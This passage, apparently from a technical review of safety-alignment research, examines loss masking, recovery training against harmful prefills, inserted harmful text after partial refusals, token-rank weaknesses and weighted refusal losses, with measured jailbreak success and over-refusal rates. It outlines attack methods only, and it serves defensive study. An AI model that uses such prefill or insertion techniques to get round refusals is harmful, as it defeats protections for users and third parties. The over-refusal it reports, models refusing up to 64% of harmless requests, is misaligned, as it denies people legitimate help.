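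The argument is still a strong one, and a related experiment supports it. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, apply the same idea to pretraining in a method they call SLUNG. A classifier labels parts of each document as high-risk or low-risk. Low-risk tokens get the ordinary loss, and high-risk tokens get one of two replacements. The masked variant gives them no loss. The unlikelihood variant gives them a penalty that grows with the probability the model assigned to them:

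$$\ell_{\text{unlikelihood}}=-\log\bigl(1-p_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i})\bigr)$$

A toxic token with a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 under this penalty, and one with a probability of 0.01 costs only 0.01.

The team took a nearly finished version of OLMo 1B, a small open model, and trained it on about 4 billion more tokens. About 5% of these came from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. The masked variant excluded both possibly toxic and definitely toxic sentences from the loss. The unlikelihood variant penalised only the definitely toxic sentences, because penalising the possibly toxic ones slightly degraded the model. For comparison, the team trained one model normally on everything, another on only the non-toxic sentences, and a third on none of the Reddit documents.

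Wang and colleagues measured how much toxic text each model produced by scoring its continuations of 2,000 text openings for toxicity. They measured how well the model recognized toxic text by training a simple linear classifier on its internal vectors to separate toxic comments from harmless ones.

The model trained normally on the toxic text produced much more toxic language than any other model. Both SLUNG variants produced less and recognised toxic text better. Training only on the non-toxic Reddit sentences did not improve recognition, so familiarity with Reddit doesn't explain the gain. The variants kept their advantage after instruction tuning. When the team increased the amount of toxic text, the masked variant's recognition kept improving while its toxic output rose much less than the normally trained model's, so the mask greatly reduced what the model learned about producing toxic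 text but did not eliminate it.

The unlikelihood variant was worse than the masked variant at predicting harmless text. Its perplexity on non-toxic Reddit documents was 17.9, compared with 17.1 for the masked variant. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) Penalizing toxic words seems to have also made the model less accurate on harmless sentences in the same style.

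In a second experiment, the team fine-tuned OLMo 1B on answers about fictional authors and treated the authors' names as the high-risk tokens. They then asked the model questions that contained the names.

| Training | Answers that used an author's name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Loss on every token | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Names masked | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Unlikelihood loss on names | 1.5% | 22.3% |

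The model trained with names masked from the loss learned many of the facts but usually wrote "he" or "she" instead of the name. Masking reduced accuracy by about a quarter compared with computing the loss on every token.

Masking made names rarer than in the untrained model, although a mask adds no penalty. Wang and colleagues suggest that removing the incentive to write the names is enough to cause this. The ordinary loss on other words also lowers the names' logits, and no target raises them again because the names are masked. In a recovery example, the loss on the refusal's first word likewise lowers the logits of harmful words that might have come next, even though the harmful prefix carries no loss.

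SLUNG provides evidence for masking, but it concerns toxic language rather than compliance with harmful requests. Its toxic sentences also appeared in ordinary documents, with no refusal after them.

### When masking harmful documents removed most of the benefit

An ablation closer to recovery training gave a less favourable result. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short comments at random points in about 10% of their pretraining documents. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half was harmless. In each comment, an imagined assistant judges the preceding text against a written list of values. The standard method computes loss on both the documents and the comments.

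For the ablation, the researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model from scratch on 100 billion tokens, keeping the loss on the comments but removing it from the harmful documents. After the same post-training, it followed the list of values about as well as a model that had never seen the comments, and was only slightly harder to jailbreak. The standard method did better on both measures.

Harmful text followed by a trained response resembles a recovery example, so this is evidence against assuming that a mask always makes a model safer. But in the harmful documents, a special marker before each comment shows that the assistant is now speaking, so the model can learn to write the document in one voice and respond to it in another. In a recovery example, the assistant writes both the harmful beginning and the refusal, so loss on the beginning would train the assistant itself to write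 harmful text.

The mask may also have hurt because the model was still learning language. Loss on harmful documents gives a model practice with their language, which could help it learn from the comments. In larger runs, Minder and colleagues trained models on the annotated documents once in the ordinary way, then repeated the documents near the end of pretraining with loss only on the comments. These models resisted jailbreaks at least as well as models that had trained on the comments throughout.

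Masking may therefore have little downside once a model has learned to process the masked text. This would also fit SLUNG, which started from an almost fully trained model. Recovery training usually starts from a pretrained model too, so the ablation that trained a model from scratch is a poor guide to how masking would affect it. This explanation is uncertain, though, because the late comments differ in timing as well as masking.

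Masked text can still do harm, because the model reads it as context for later predictions. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) studies this with corrupted words. When the replacements were predictable, the wrong word did more damage as context than as a target, so masking its loss left most of the damage. Keeping the loss and adding a label to the corrupted token's input worked better, because later predictions could use the label. In recovery training, the developer wants the model to read the harmful prefix, but if the mask ends before the prefix does, the model also trains on writing the rest of it.

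### Masking a single control token

A developer who labels harmful text must also decide whether to train the model to predict the label. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) inserts a warning tag into harmful documents as ordinary text and trains the model to predict it. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) also includes its labels in the loss during fine-tuning, because the model has to write a safety judgement after each segment of its answer. Minder and colleagues instead mask the marker that introduces their comments.

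O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tested this choice in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They added a new control token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter model and trained the model on documents about AI systems that behave badly only in a mode named by that token. After ordinary instruction tuning, they fine-tuned the model on dangerous medical, financial and sports advice, with the token in the system prompt. They hoped the model would tie the bad behaviour to the token and behave well without it.

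The method partly worked. Without the token in the prompt, the main model gave misaligned answers to 21% of new questions asking for advice, compared with 49% for a model trained without the special documents. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%.

In their main models, the team masked the loss wherever the control token was the target. As an ablation, they trained another model with the same data and settings but without this mask. The two models were equally safe before fine-tuning on dangerous advice. Afterwards, the masked model was markedly safer when the prompt did not contain the token. It also kept slightly more general ability and was about as likely as the unmasked model to pick up harmless writing styles from the fine-tuning data.

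O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the reason for the difference is poorly understood. The mask covered only the control token, and both models trained on the harmful text around it, so the result is not evidence about masking harmful prefixes. They also made the comparison at only one model size, and their method did not work consistently in a smaller model.

One possible explanation is that a model trained to predict the token learns which ordinary words tend to come before it, and those words could then partly trigger the bad behaviour without the token. Such cues affected even the masked model, whose share of misaligned answers about advice rose from 21% to 51% when the system prompt mentioned "quarantine mode" in plain English. A simpler possibility is that the unmasked model sometimes writes the token itself and so enters the mode. Comparing how the two models respond to related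 words would test the first explanation, and searching their answers for the token would test the second.

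## How far trained recovery extends: longer prefills, later positions and less likely tokens

After training on recovery examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave fully harmful answers to under 5% of requests when Qi and colleagues prefilled up to 40 harmful tokens. Their goal was more ambitious than this test. They wanted the rest of a harmful answer to be improbable after any number of its tokens, or at least after a large number:

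$$\pi_\theta(h_{>k}\mid x,\,h_{\le k})\ \text{ is low for every } k \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } |h|$$

Their training examples stopped at *k* = 100. The goal also covers only answers that are harmful from the first word, and it concerns the probability of harmful text rather than its rank among the alternatives. Later experiments examined longer prefills, harmful text that follows a partial refusal, and the ranking of harmful tokens.

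### Longer prefills

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang and colleagues tested prefills of up to 2,500 tokens, far longer than the 25-token prefill that removed most refusals. Aligned models rarely write harmful answers that long, so the team collected them from a GPT model after undoing its safety training. As the prefills grew, the refusal rates of ordinary aligned models fell towards zero. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model that the team considers deeply aligned, refused less than a quarter of requests after a 100-token prefill.

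The team also tested versions of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-2-7B that had been trained to recover from harmful prefixes of up to about 100 tokens. After harmful prefixes of 500 tokens, these models refused about 40% of the time on average. The table gives refusal rates at that length for Gemma and for two versions of a defence that Zhang and colleagues propose.

| Test set | Ordinary Gemma | Recovery training | Inserted marker | Classifier at the marker |
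|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.4% | 58.1% | 90.8% | 100.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.0% | 56.0% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| HEx-PHI | 1.3% | 47.0% | 79.2% | 99.7% |
| StrongREJECT | 0.0% | 61.3% | 93.6% | 100.0% |

After recovery training, Gemma still refused more than half of requests when the prefill was five times as long as the longest training prefix. Llama-2 must have done worse, refusing about 25% if the average gives both models equal weight. Zhang and colleagues conclude that recovery training only moves the failure point to a later position, and that refusals collapse again once a prefill is longer than the training prefixes, but "collapse" is too strong a word for Gemma's result.

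The scoring counts only refusals in the next 50 tokens. If Gemma had the same 56% chance of refusing in each further stretch of 50 tokens, it would refuse within 150 tokens 91% of the time. That estimate is probably too high, since a model that has not refused in one stretch may be less likely to refuse in the next.

These experiments also provide some evidence on over-refusal, which Qi and colleagues' tests lacked. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests containing alarming words, Gemma refused 12.8% with recovery training and 14.0% without it. Zhang and colleagues say recovery training substantially increases over-refusal, but they seem to have found this in Llama-2, not in Gemma.

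Lyu and colleagues tested shorter prefixes and found that recovery weakened gradually as the prefixes got longer. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on recovery examples with 50-token harmful prefixes. Its attack success rate was 3.8% after 25 harmful tokens, 9.0% after 50, 13.2% after 75 and 20.9% after 100. With the same training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 4.2% at 50 tokens to 20.6% at 75. Both models handled prefixes shorter than 50 tokens well but did worse on longer ones.

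Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between ordinary instruction tuning, which rewards smooth continuation, and recovery training, which rewards an abrupt stop. In their account, instruction tuning has more influence as the harmful text gets longer. A simpler possibility is that the training data never included refusals so late in a response. Training on prefixes of 500 tokens would help distinguish the two explanations. If the missing examples are the main problem, this training should restore refusals at that length without much loss of fluency on ordinary tasks.

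### What the model still recognises late in an answer

The defence in *Any-Depth Alignment* runs while the model is writing and does not change its parameters. In the standard version, the software pauses the answer every 100 tokens, copies the conversation so far and adds the marker tokens that open an assistant's turn. The model then continues the copy for up to 20 tokens. If it refuses, the software stops the original answer and shows the user the refusal. Otherwise, the software discards the copy and the model resumes the original answer.

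The other version generates no extra text and relies on the linear classifier's output at an inserted marker. This takes about 25 milliseconds regardless of the answer's length, whereas a separate safety model took nearly 500 milliseconds on a 10,000-token answer.

The markers are useful late in an answer because the model has more evidence by then. Right after the request, the vectors for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped. As the answer grew longer, they separated at the inserted markers but overlapped more at the last word written. Zhang and colleagues also found that, on one harmful prompt, several internal features associated with refusal in Gemma-2 were almost inactive throughout the harmful text and became active at the inserted marker.

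A comparison across models shows more clearly than the prefill results that recognising harm and refusing are separate abilities. The next table gives attack success on 50 AdvBench requests, averaged over four methods that disguise a request or add text to it to prevent a refusal. In this comparison, the models wrote the answers themselves, and the defences checked them every 25 tokens.

| Model | No defence | Inserted marker | Classifier at the marker |
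|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.0% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.0% | 7.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76.5% | 19.5% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.0% | 31.5% | 5.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 98.0% | 60.0% | 2.0% |

The classifier worked about equally well on all five models, but the inserted marker produced far fewer refusals in some than in others. Ministral evidently represents the harm in its own answers about as clearly as Llama-2 does, but it lacks a strong tendency to refuse, even at the start of a turn.

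These results are also better evidence that the classifier works than its near-perfect scores on prefills. Its harmful training examples came from the same kind of misaligned GPT model that supplied the prefills, while the harmless ones came from other collections. The classifier could therefore have relied partly on that model's style when scoring prefills, but not when the tested models wrote their own answers.

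Recovery training may therefore only need to connect a model's existing ability to recognise harm to its choice of the next word, which would help explain why 256 examples were enough for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The decline with length suggests that the training makes this connection mainly in contexts like those in the examples.

### Harmful text after a refusal has begun

A prefill puts harmful text at the start of the answer. Lyu and colleagues instead let the answer open with part of a refusal and then inserted a short harmful passage. The attack success rate was above 75% for both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B, and it generally rose with the length of the harmful passage. This suggests that safety does not depend only on the opening. Lyu and colleagues again attribute the result to autoregressive consistency, meaning that the model follows its most recent text.

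Their remedy is to train on such contexts. In the notation of recovery examples, the context is the request *x*, the first *i* tokens of a refusal *r* and the first *q* tokens of a harmful answer *h*. The target is the whole refusal from its first word:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ins}}=-\log p_\theta\bigl(r\mid x,\ r_{\le i^*},\ h_{\le q}\bigr)$$

The harmful passage carries no loss and is always 50 tokens long, but its position *i*\* changes. For each example, the method draws 32 random positions in the refusal and picks the one where the current model is most inclined to continue the harm. It measures this with a margin:

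$$\Phi(i)=\frac1T\log p_\theta(h_{q+1:q+T}\mid c_i)-\max_{s\in S}\frac1{|s|}\log p_\theta(s\mid c_i)$$

Here *cᵢ* is the context with the harmful passage at position *i*, *T* is the number of further harmful tokens included in the calculation, and *S* is a set of four stock refusal openings such as "I am unable". Suppose that, at one position, the model gives the next harmful tokens an average probability of 0.6 and the most likely refusal opening an average of 0.05 per token. These averages are geometric because the formula averages logarithms. The margin is log(0.6/0.05), or 2.48. If both averages are 0.3 at another position, the margin there is 0, so the method uses the first position for training.

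Lyu and colleagues compared this method with two others on Llama-2-7B-Chat: training on plain refusals with no harmful text in the context, and training on ordinary recovery examples with 50-token prefixes. All three methods used the same 256 harmful requests and gave half the weight to harmless instructions. The table shows attack success on HEx-PHI.

| Training | 50-token prefill | 100-token prefill | 50 tokens after a partial refusal | 100 tokens after a partial refusal |
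|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 80.4% | 84.3% | 80.4% | 85.8% |
| Recovery examples | 9.0% | 20.9% | 22.3% | 34.3% |
| Inserted harmful text | 11.0% | 21.2% | 3.4% | 5.9% |

The top row is the control that Qi and colleagues' experiment lacked. Extra plain refusals left the model with almost no defence against prefills, so nearly all of the benefit of recovery examples must come from their harmful prefixes.

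Training on prefills partly protects against inserted text. With 50 harmful tokens, recovery examples cut attack success from 80.4% to 22.3%, three quarters of the improvement from training on inserted text. Lyu and colleagues say that training on prefills "transfers poorly" to inserted text, which understates the effect. The remaining weakness also appears in other models. After the same recovery training, attack success with inserted text was 23.7% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 17.0% for Gemma-2-9B.

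Some of the gap may come from the scoring, which counts an attack as successful if no refusal phrase appears in the next 50 tokens. After a partial refusal, a model might drop the harmful topic and finish its earlier explanation of why it won't help. This answer is safe but may contain no new refusal phrase. Training on inserted text teaches the model to restart the refusal from the beginning, which almost guarantees a new refusal phrase.

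The training data may also allow a shortcut. The context already contains the start of the refusal that the model has to produce, and language models copy earlier text easily, so a model could learn to look for an interrupted refusal and repeat it. This would explain why the model trained on inserted text did better after a partial refusal than on prefills, where there is nothing to copy. The difference is even larger in Gemma-2-9B, at 2.1% for inserted text and 18.1% for prefills. Gemma did better on prefills after ordinary recovery training, at 13.5%.

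The experiment does not show how much choosing the worst position contributes, because it has no comparison that inserts harmful text at random positions. Lyu and colleagues also do not report over-refusal or general ability after training. They found lower attack success on four kinds of disguised or optimised request. The largest drop, from 34.5% to 2.5%, is relative to the original chat model rather than the model with recovery training.

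### Probability and rank

Even in a context that training has covered, a model that almost always refuses may still rank harmful tokens just below the refusal tokens. *Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment*, an ICML 2026 paper, argues that recovery training should match the ranks of tokens in its target distribution as well as their probabilities.

An example shows how the two can differ. Suppose a model is partway through a harmful answer and gives the next harmful word a probability of 0.90 and "I", the start of a refusal, a probability of 0.001. Recovery training then raises the probability of "I" to 0.97. If the other tokens keep their relative proportions, the result is as follows.

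| Next token | Before training | After training | Rank after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.001 | 0.970 | 1 |
| The next harmful word | 0.900 | 0.027 | 2 |
| All other tokens together | 0.099 | 0.003 | 3 and below |

The loss falls from 6.91 to 0.03, so further training can reduce it very little here. The loss would also be 0.03 if the harmful word had a probability of one in a million, because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct token, not on how the other tokens share the remaining 0.03 of probability.

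The gradient does push the harmful word down, but not past its competitors. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) describes cross-entropy as moving probability from all the other tokens to the target. Because the push on each token's logit is proportional to its probability, a step of size η changes the gap between the logits of two wrong tokens *a* and *b* by

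$$\Delta(z_a-z_b)=-\eta\,(p_a-p_b)$$

If *a* is more probable, the gap shrinks. The difference between the pushes approaches zero as the two tokens' probabilities get closer, so with small steps *b* never overtakes *a*. Within a single context, then, cross-entropy on refusals can't make a harmful word less probable than a harmless one if the harmful word started out more probable. In a real network, training in other contexts changes the same parameters and could alter the order.

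Similar refusals make the problem worse. If every refusal in the data opens with "I", the model can reach a low loss on the first token by giving "I" nearly all the probability, and a harmful word can still rank second. With ten equally common opening words, the best fit would rank all ten above every harmful word. More varied refusals should therefore help somewhat, but they would not affect how the remaining words are ranked.

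In ordinary use, the model rarely picks the second-ranked word, so it would appear safe in a test of sampled answers. Qi and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens that together hold 60% of the probability, which in this example means "I" every time. Without that restriction, if the probabilities stayed the same at each step, the model would pick the harmful word three times in a row about once in 50,000 attempts.

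The risk arises when someone else controls how the model's predictions become text, as anyone who runs an open-weight model does. *Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment* shows that such a person can still extract harmful content from models trained on recovery examples, because harmful tokens remain among the model's top candidates. KL divergence would not reveal this. In the worked example, the trained model's divergence from the earlier one is about 6.6, which is very large, but the harmful word is still the second most likely. A KL curve that stays high throughout the answer, like the one in *SAVeR²*, therefore does not rule out the problem.

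### Changing the rank of harmful tokens

The paper's remedy, PRESTO, acts on attention. At each position, attention gives the earlier positions weights that add up to 1, and these determine how much the model draws on each one. PRESTO adds a penalty for attention to the harmful prefill. In its simplest form, such a penalty would look like this, where *aⱼ* is the attention on token *j*, *H* is the set of harmful prefill tokens and γ sets the penalty's strength:

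$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}+\gamma\sum_{j\in H}a_j$$

If 60% of the attention falls on the prefill, the penalty is 0.6γ, and the model can reduce it by attending more to the request. This could change token ranks. The next word of a half-finished harmful sentence is likely mainly because the model attends to that sentence. If the model largely ignores the sentence, the word becomes less likely, even if training never targets it.

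The mean StrongREJECT score, which rates how harmful and useful an answer is, reportedly fell by a factor of up to 4.7 across three open models. This best-case ratio doesn't show how much risk remains, because a fall from 0.70 to 0.15 and one from 0.07 to 0.015 both give about the same ratio.

The marker inserted in *Any-Depth Alignment* works better late in an answer, where the model can use the harmful text as evidence, whereas PRESTO trains the model to attend less to that text. This should matter little when the request is openly harmful. When a request is disguised, however, the answer may be the clearest sign of harm, and a model that ignores it could miss the problem.

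A loss can also lower the rank of harmful tokens by acting on them directly. The table compares how strongly three losses push down the logit of a harmful token with probability *p*. For direct preference optimisation (DPO), *c* is a factor that shrinks as the model comes to favour the safe answer.

| Loss | Push | At *p* = 0.90 | At *p* = 0.027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on the refusal | *p* | 0.90 | 0.027 |
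| Unlikelihood loss on the harmful token | *p* | 0.90 | 0.027 |
| DPO with the harmful answer rejected | *c*(1 − *p*) | 0.10*c* | 0.97*c* |

Cross-entropy and the unlikelihood loss both stop pushing the harmful token's probability down once it is low. DPO pushes harder as the token becomes less probable, until *c* shrinks, so it can make the token less probable than harmless alternatives. It does this only for the words in the rejected answer, and other wordings of the same harmful content may become more probable.

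Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, describe a form of DPO that keeps *c* from fading permanently. They sort pairs of safe and unsafe answers from easy to hard and train in three stages, making the current model the new reference after each stage. Because *c* depends on how far the model has moved from its reference, each change of reference returns *c* to its starting value. The gap between the log-probabilities of safe and unsafe answers jumped at each new stage. Across five attacks, one of them a prefill, attack success averaged 16.5 percentage points lower than with standard DPO. They report that the method extended safety beyond the first few tokens without using recovery examples. They measured probabilities, so whether the harmful tokens also fell in rank is still untested.

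Preference data also need to be checked for safety. In one of the two public datasets used, 82% of the answers labelled as preferred were unsafe. In the other, 87% of the rejected answers were safe, so standard DPO on it would mostly lower the probability of harmless text.

Bach and colleagues penalise tokens the base model favours, which could in principle change tokens' ranks too, but they tested their models only with ordinary attacks.

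### Whether depth is still a useful idea

Lyu and colleagues call depth an incomplete objective, and their results support that without undermining the original diagnosis. A model trained on plain refusals still failed four times out of five after a harmful prefill, and including harmful contexts in the training data still fixed most of this. The results are evidence against treating depth as a single number of tokens. A model might withstand a 100-token prefill but fail when 50 harmful tokens follow a partial refusal, so it matters which contexts training has covered as well as how far into the answer they reach. Separately, harmful tokens can stay near the top of the ranking even in contexts that training has covered.

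Qi and colleagues noted that the depth of safety alignment may have several dimensions, such as whether safety survives further training. Gemma-2-9B with recovery training does badly on that dimension. Zhang and colleagues found that 50 steps of fine-tuning on Alpaca cut its refusals after a 100-token prefill from 90% to 10%.

Recovery examples also leave it unclear whether the model should react to the request or to what it has written. The requests in Qi and colleagues' data are always openly harmful, so a model can fit the examples by learning to stop whenever it gets such a request, without judging its own output. Such a model would do well on prefills and poorly on disguised requests. Gemma's results are consistent with this, since recovery training lowered its average attack success on disguised and optimised requests only from 76.5% to 62.5%, and the rate rose slightly on one of the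 four methods. Llama-2's average on the same attacks fell from 47% to 12%, so the training does not always produce this narrow rule.

Researchers could test this by adding examples in which an innocent-looking request leads to a harmful answer and the model refuses once the harm is apparent. To learn from these examples, a model would have to read its own answer. Researchers could then compare it with a model trained on ordinary recovery examples, using long prefills, inserted text and a measure of rank. The comparison would show whether learning to judge the answer carries over to all three tests or whether each needs its own training.

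## Training refusal at every position and giving refusal words extra weight

A recovery example trains the model to switch from harmful text to a refusal at one point, where the developer cut off the harmful answer. Researchers have tried two ways of getting more out of the same data. One adds refusal targets at more positions, so that a single harmful answer can train the model to stop at hundreds of points. The other keeps the same positions but gives chosen tokens of the refusal, such as "cannot", a larger token weight. In the published ablations, adding positions has made a much larger difference than adding weight, but it has also made models refuse far more harmless requests.

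### One word as the target everywhere

*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* describes refusal position bias and proposes decoupled refusal training (DeRTa) as a remedy. Its loss has two parts. In the notation of recovery examples, with *x* for the request, *h* for the harmful answer and *r* for the refusal, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DeRTa}}=-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,\,h_{<k})\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{|h|}\log\pi_\theta(\text{sorry}\mid x,\,h_{<t})$$

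The first part is an ordinary recovery example with a masked harmful prefix of random length, from nothing to almost the whole answer. The second part trains the model to predict the word "sorry" at every position in the complete harmful answer.

| Context | Next word in the harmful answer | Target in the second part |
|---|---|---|
| The question | H₁ | sorry |
| The question, H₁ | H₂ | sorry |
| The question, H₁ H₂ | H₃ | sorry |

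Masks and weights can't produce the last column, so the developer has to replace the target. This takes little computation because a transformer predicts a next token at every position in a single pass. Covering every position in a 300-token harmful answer with recovery examples would take 300 copies, each cut off at a different token.

The second part also changes the balance of the loss. With a 20-token refusal and a 300-token harmful answer, at least 300 of the 320 targets in the two sums are the word "Sorry", which gives it 94% of the weight. When the team trained all the parameters of its smaller models, it dropped 95% of these targets, which has the same average effect as giving each a token weight of 0.05. In this example, about 15 would remain and make up 43% of all targets. The method still worked with this reduction. According to *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, attack success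 on LLaMA3-8B averaged 57.3% over five attacks after ordinary safety tuning and 9.6% after DeRTa.

Only the first part teaches the model what to write after "sorry". Qi and colleagues found that even base models tend to finish a refusal when given its opening.

### What the extra positions added

The main ablation used the base version of LLaMA3-70B. The training data combined 60,000 ordinary instructions with 3,000 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The baseline, ordinary safety tuning, used 6,000 harmful requests with refusals. The six tests were four black-box attacks, which need only the ability to send prompts, and two white-box attacks, which assume more access to the model. The table gives the average attack success rate for each group and the rates for two individual tests.

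| Training | Four black-box tests | Two white-box tests | Request hidden in a coding task | Request rewritten as text to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety tuning | 63.6% | 84.5% | 86.0% | 95.0% |
| Harmful prefixes | 55.8% | 30.5% | 88.0% | 25.0% |
| "Sorry" at every position | 17.6% | 8.5% | 28.0% | 5.0% |
| Both | 11.8% | 3.0% | 21.5% | 4.0% |

Harmful prefixes alone helped a lot when the request was framed as text to continue, which resembles a prefill. They didn't help with the coding task, where the harmful request emerges only as the model completes the code. But the per-position target cut the rate on that task from 86% to 28%.

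To test whether this came simply from having harmful answers in the data, the team trained another model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), using the same harmful answers as rejected responses. That model showed no improvement on the coding task, which makes explicit practice at switching a better explanation than exposure to harmful answers. But the ablation changes two things at once, because the per-position target both spreads refusals over more contexts and adds hundreds of refusal targets per example. Giving the same total weight to ordinary recovery examples would separate the two, but the ablation doesn't include that control.

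The trained models did refuse later in their answers. In safe responses, 50% to 55% of refusal words came after the start for the versions of DeRTa, compared with about 20% after ordinary tuning. With the per-position target, 22.3% of responses contained a refusal word beyond the thirtieth token. Because a refusal is of little use after the model has already given harmful instructions, the team rescored the answers and counted any harmful step as a failure. In almost all cases, the model had refused before giving a harmful step.

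### The cost in harmless requests

DeRTa made over-refusal much worse. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests with alarming words, LLaMA3-70B refused 18.8% after ordinary safety tuning and 64.0% after DeRTa. Adding 200 borderline examples to the training data lowered the rate to 18.0% but raised average attack success over the six tests from 8.8% to 13.2%. This is a good trade, since attack success was 70.6% after ordinary tuning.

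The repair probably looks a little better than it is, because the 200 examples came from XSTest and the team tested on the rest. Many of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts are close variants of each other. If all 200 examples were harmless, only 50 harmless prompts remained, and 18.0% would mean nine refusals. With so few prompts, the true rate could plausibly be from 10% to 31%. Even 31% is less than half of 64%, so the improvement is real, but it may be smaller on unfamiliar kinds of harmless requests.

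The rise is easy to explain because the training data contained tens of thousands of plainly harmless requests and thousands of plainly harmful ones, with nothing in between. A model can separate the two groups by detecting alarming words, and the loss doesn't train it to make finer distinctions.

### Weights taken from a safer model

The second design requires choosing which tokens get more weight. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) derives the weights by comparing two models. The paper starts from a method that combines recovery examples with an unlearning term, which lowers the probability of harmful answers. The weighted version multiplies the loss on each refusal token by a weight βₜ.

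The derivation starts from a standard problem in reinforcement learning. Suppose each possible next token *v* earns a reward ρ(*v*), and a model should maximise its expected reward without straying too far from a reference model:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{v\sim\pi}[\rho(v)]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The solution raises the probability of tokens with high rewards, where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1:

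$$\pi^*(v)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)\,e^{\rho(v)}}{Z}\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \rho(v)=\log\frac{\pi^*(v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)}+\log Z$$

A developer who already has a safer model π\* can therefore work backwards and find the reward it implies. Zhao and colleagues leave out log *Z*, divide the reward by a temperature τ and take the exponential:

$$\beta_t=\exp\!\left(\frac{\rho_t}{\tau}\right)=\left(\frac{\pi^*(r_t\mid x,h_{<k},r_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r_t\mid x,h_{<k},r_{<t})}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

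With τ = 1, these weights have a simple meaning. If the training tokens were samples from the reference model, the weighted loss would on average be

$$-\sum_v \pi_{\text{ref}}(v)\,\frac{\pi^*(v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)}\,\log\pi_\theta(v)=-\sum_v\pi^*(v)\log\pi_\theta(v)$$

This is the loss for imitating the safer model. The equivalence is only loose in practice, since the reference model would seldom have written these refusals after the harmful text they follow, and the main experiments use τ = 5.

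A temperature of 5 reduces the differences between weights. If the reference model gives "cannot" a probability of 0.01 after a harmful prefix and the safer model gives it 0.50, the ratio is 50 but the weight is 2.19. A word whose probability rises from 0.80 to 0.82 gets a weight of about 1, and one whose probability falls from 0.30 to 0.20 gets 0.92. A weight of 2 requires a ratio of 32.

Zhao and colleagues use a DPO-trained model as the safer one, even though their paper argues that DPO learns refusals poorly. It still seems to work well enough for finding the words that matter. Robustness to prefills hardly changed when they tried other temperatures, a different function of the ratio, and a jailbroken model as the reference. This makes the method easy to tune, but it also suggests that the exact weights don't matter very much.

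The weights still depend on the context. In examples with a harmful prefix, words like "cannot" received high weights, along with some noise. In plain refusals, the meaningful words mostly did not receive high weights. This fits the formula, because an aligned reference model already refuses plain requests, so the safer model has little to improve.

### With and without the reward-based weights

The next table shows results for the same method with equal weights and with reward-based weights. The first four rows are attack success rates, and the last is the reported over-refusal rate on XSTest.

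| Test | Llama-3-8B, equal | Llama-3-8B, weighted | Gemma-2-2B, equal | Gemma-2-2B, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled answers | 5.5% | 3.4% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Harmful conversations over several turns | 48.9% | 44.7% | 52.5% | 34.7% |
| Optimised text added to the request (GCG) | 9.3% | 9.3% | 10.6% | 10.3% |
| Automatically rewritten requests (AutoDAN) | 9.5% | 8.8% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Over-refusal | 40.7% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 44.0% |

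On prefilled answers, the weights could add little because recovery examples alone had already cut the original Llama model's failure rate from 54.7% to 7.1%. The largest gain was Gemma's on long conversations. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the weights encourage refusal after a longer stretch of harmful text. Llama's results on long conversations differ by about four conversations out of 94, so the gain may not be general.

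The over-refusal figures may be unreliable. The paper reports the same pair of rates for both models, which may be a copying error. It also describes the test as 350 safe prompts, but XSTest contains only 250 safe prompts. If the other 100 were harmful, some of the "over-refusals" were correct, which would help explain why even the original Llama model refused 40.9%.

The weights appear to have raised over-refusal by about three points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prefixes may be the cause. They cut harmful answers at random points, so some prefixes are still harmless, and extra weight on "cannot" then trains the model to stop and refuse after harmless text. This objection applies more strongly to DeRTa, whose second part trains the model to say "sorry" even after "Here are the steps". Longer training may reduce over-refusal, since the weighted Gemma model's rate fell over ten passes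 through the data while its resistance to prefills improved.

### Weights from a teacher's confidence and a student's mistakes

Many models refuse a harmful request in English but comply when it is translated. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model to close this gap, using a frozen copy of the model as its teacher. The teacher receives the request in the target language, its English version and an instruction to reason in English. The student, which is the model being trained, receives only the target-language request. Training reduces the KL divergence between their predictions at each token of a response, which either the teacher or the student can generate.

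The weight on a token is the product of two factors. Let *y*\*ₜ be the teacher's most likely token at position *t*, and let *H*₃₂ be the entropy of the teacher's 32 most likely tokens, a measure of how evenly its probability is spread over them:

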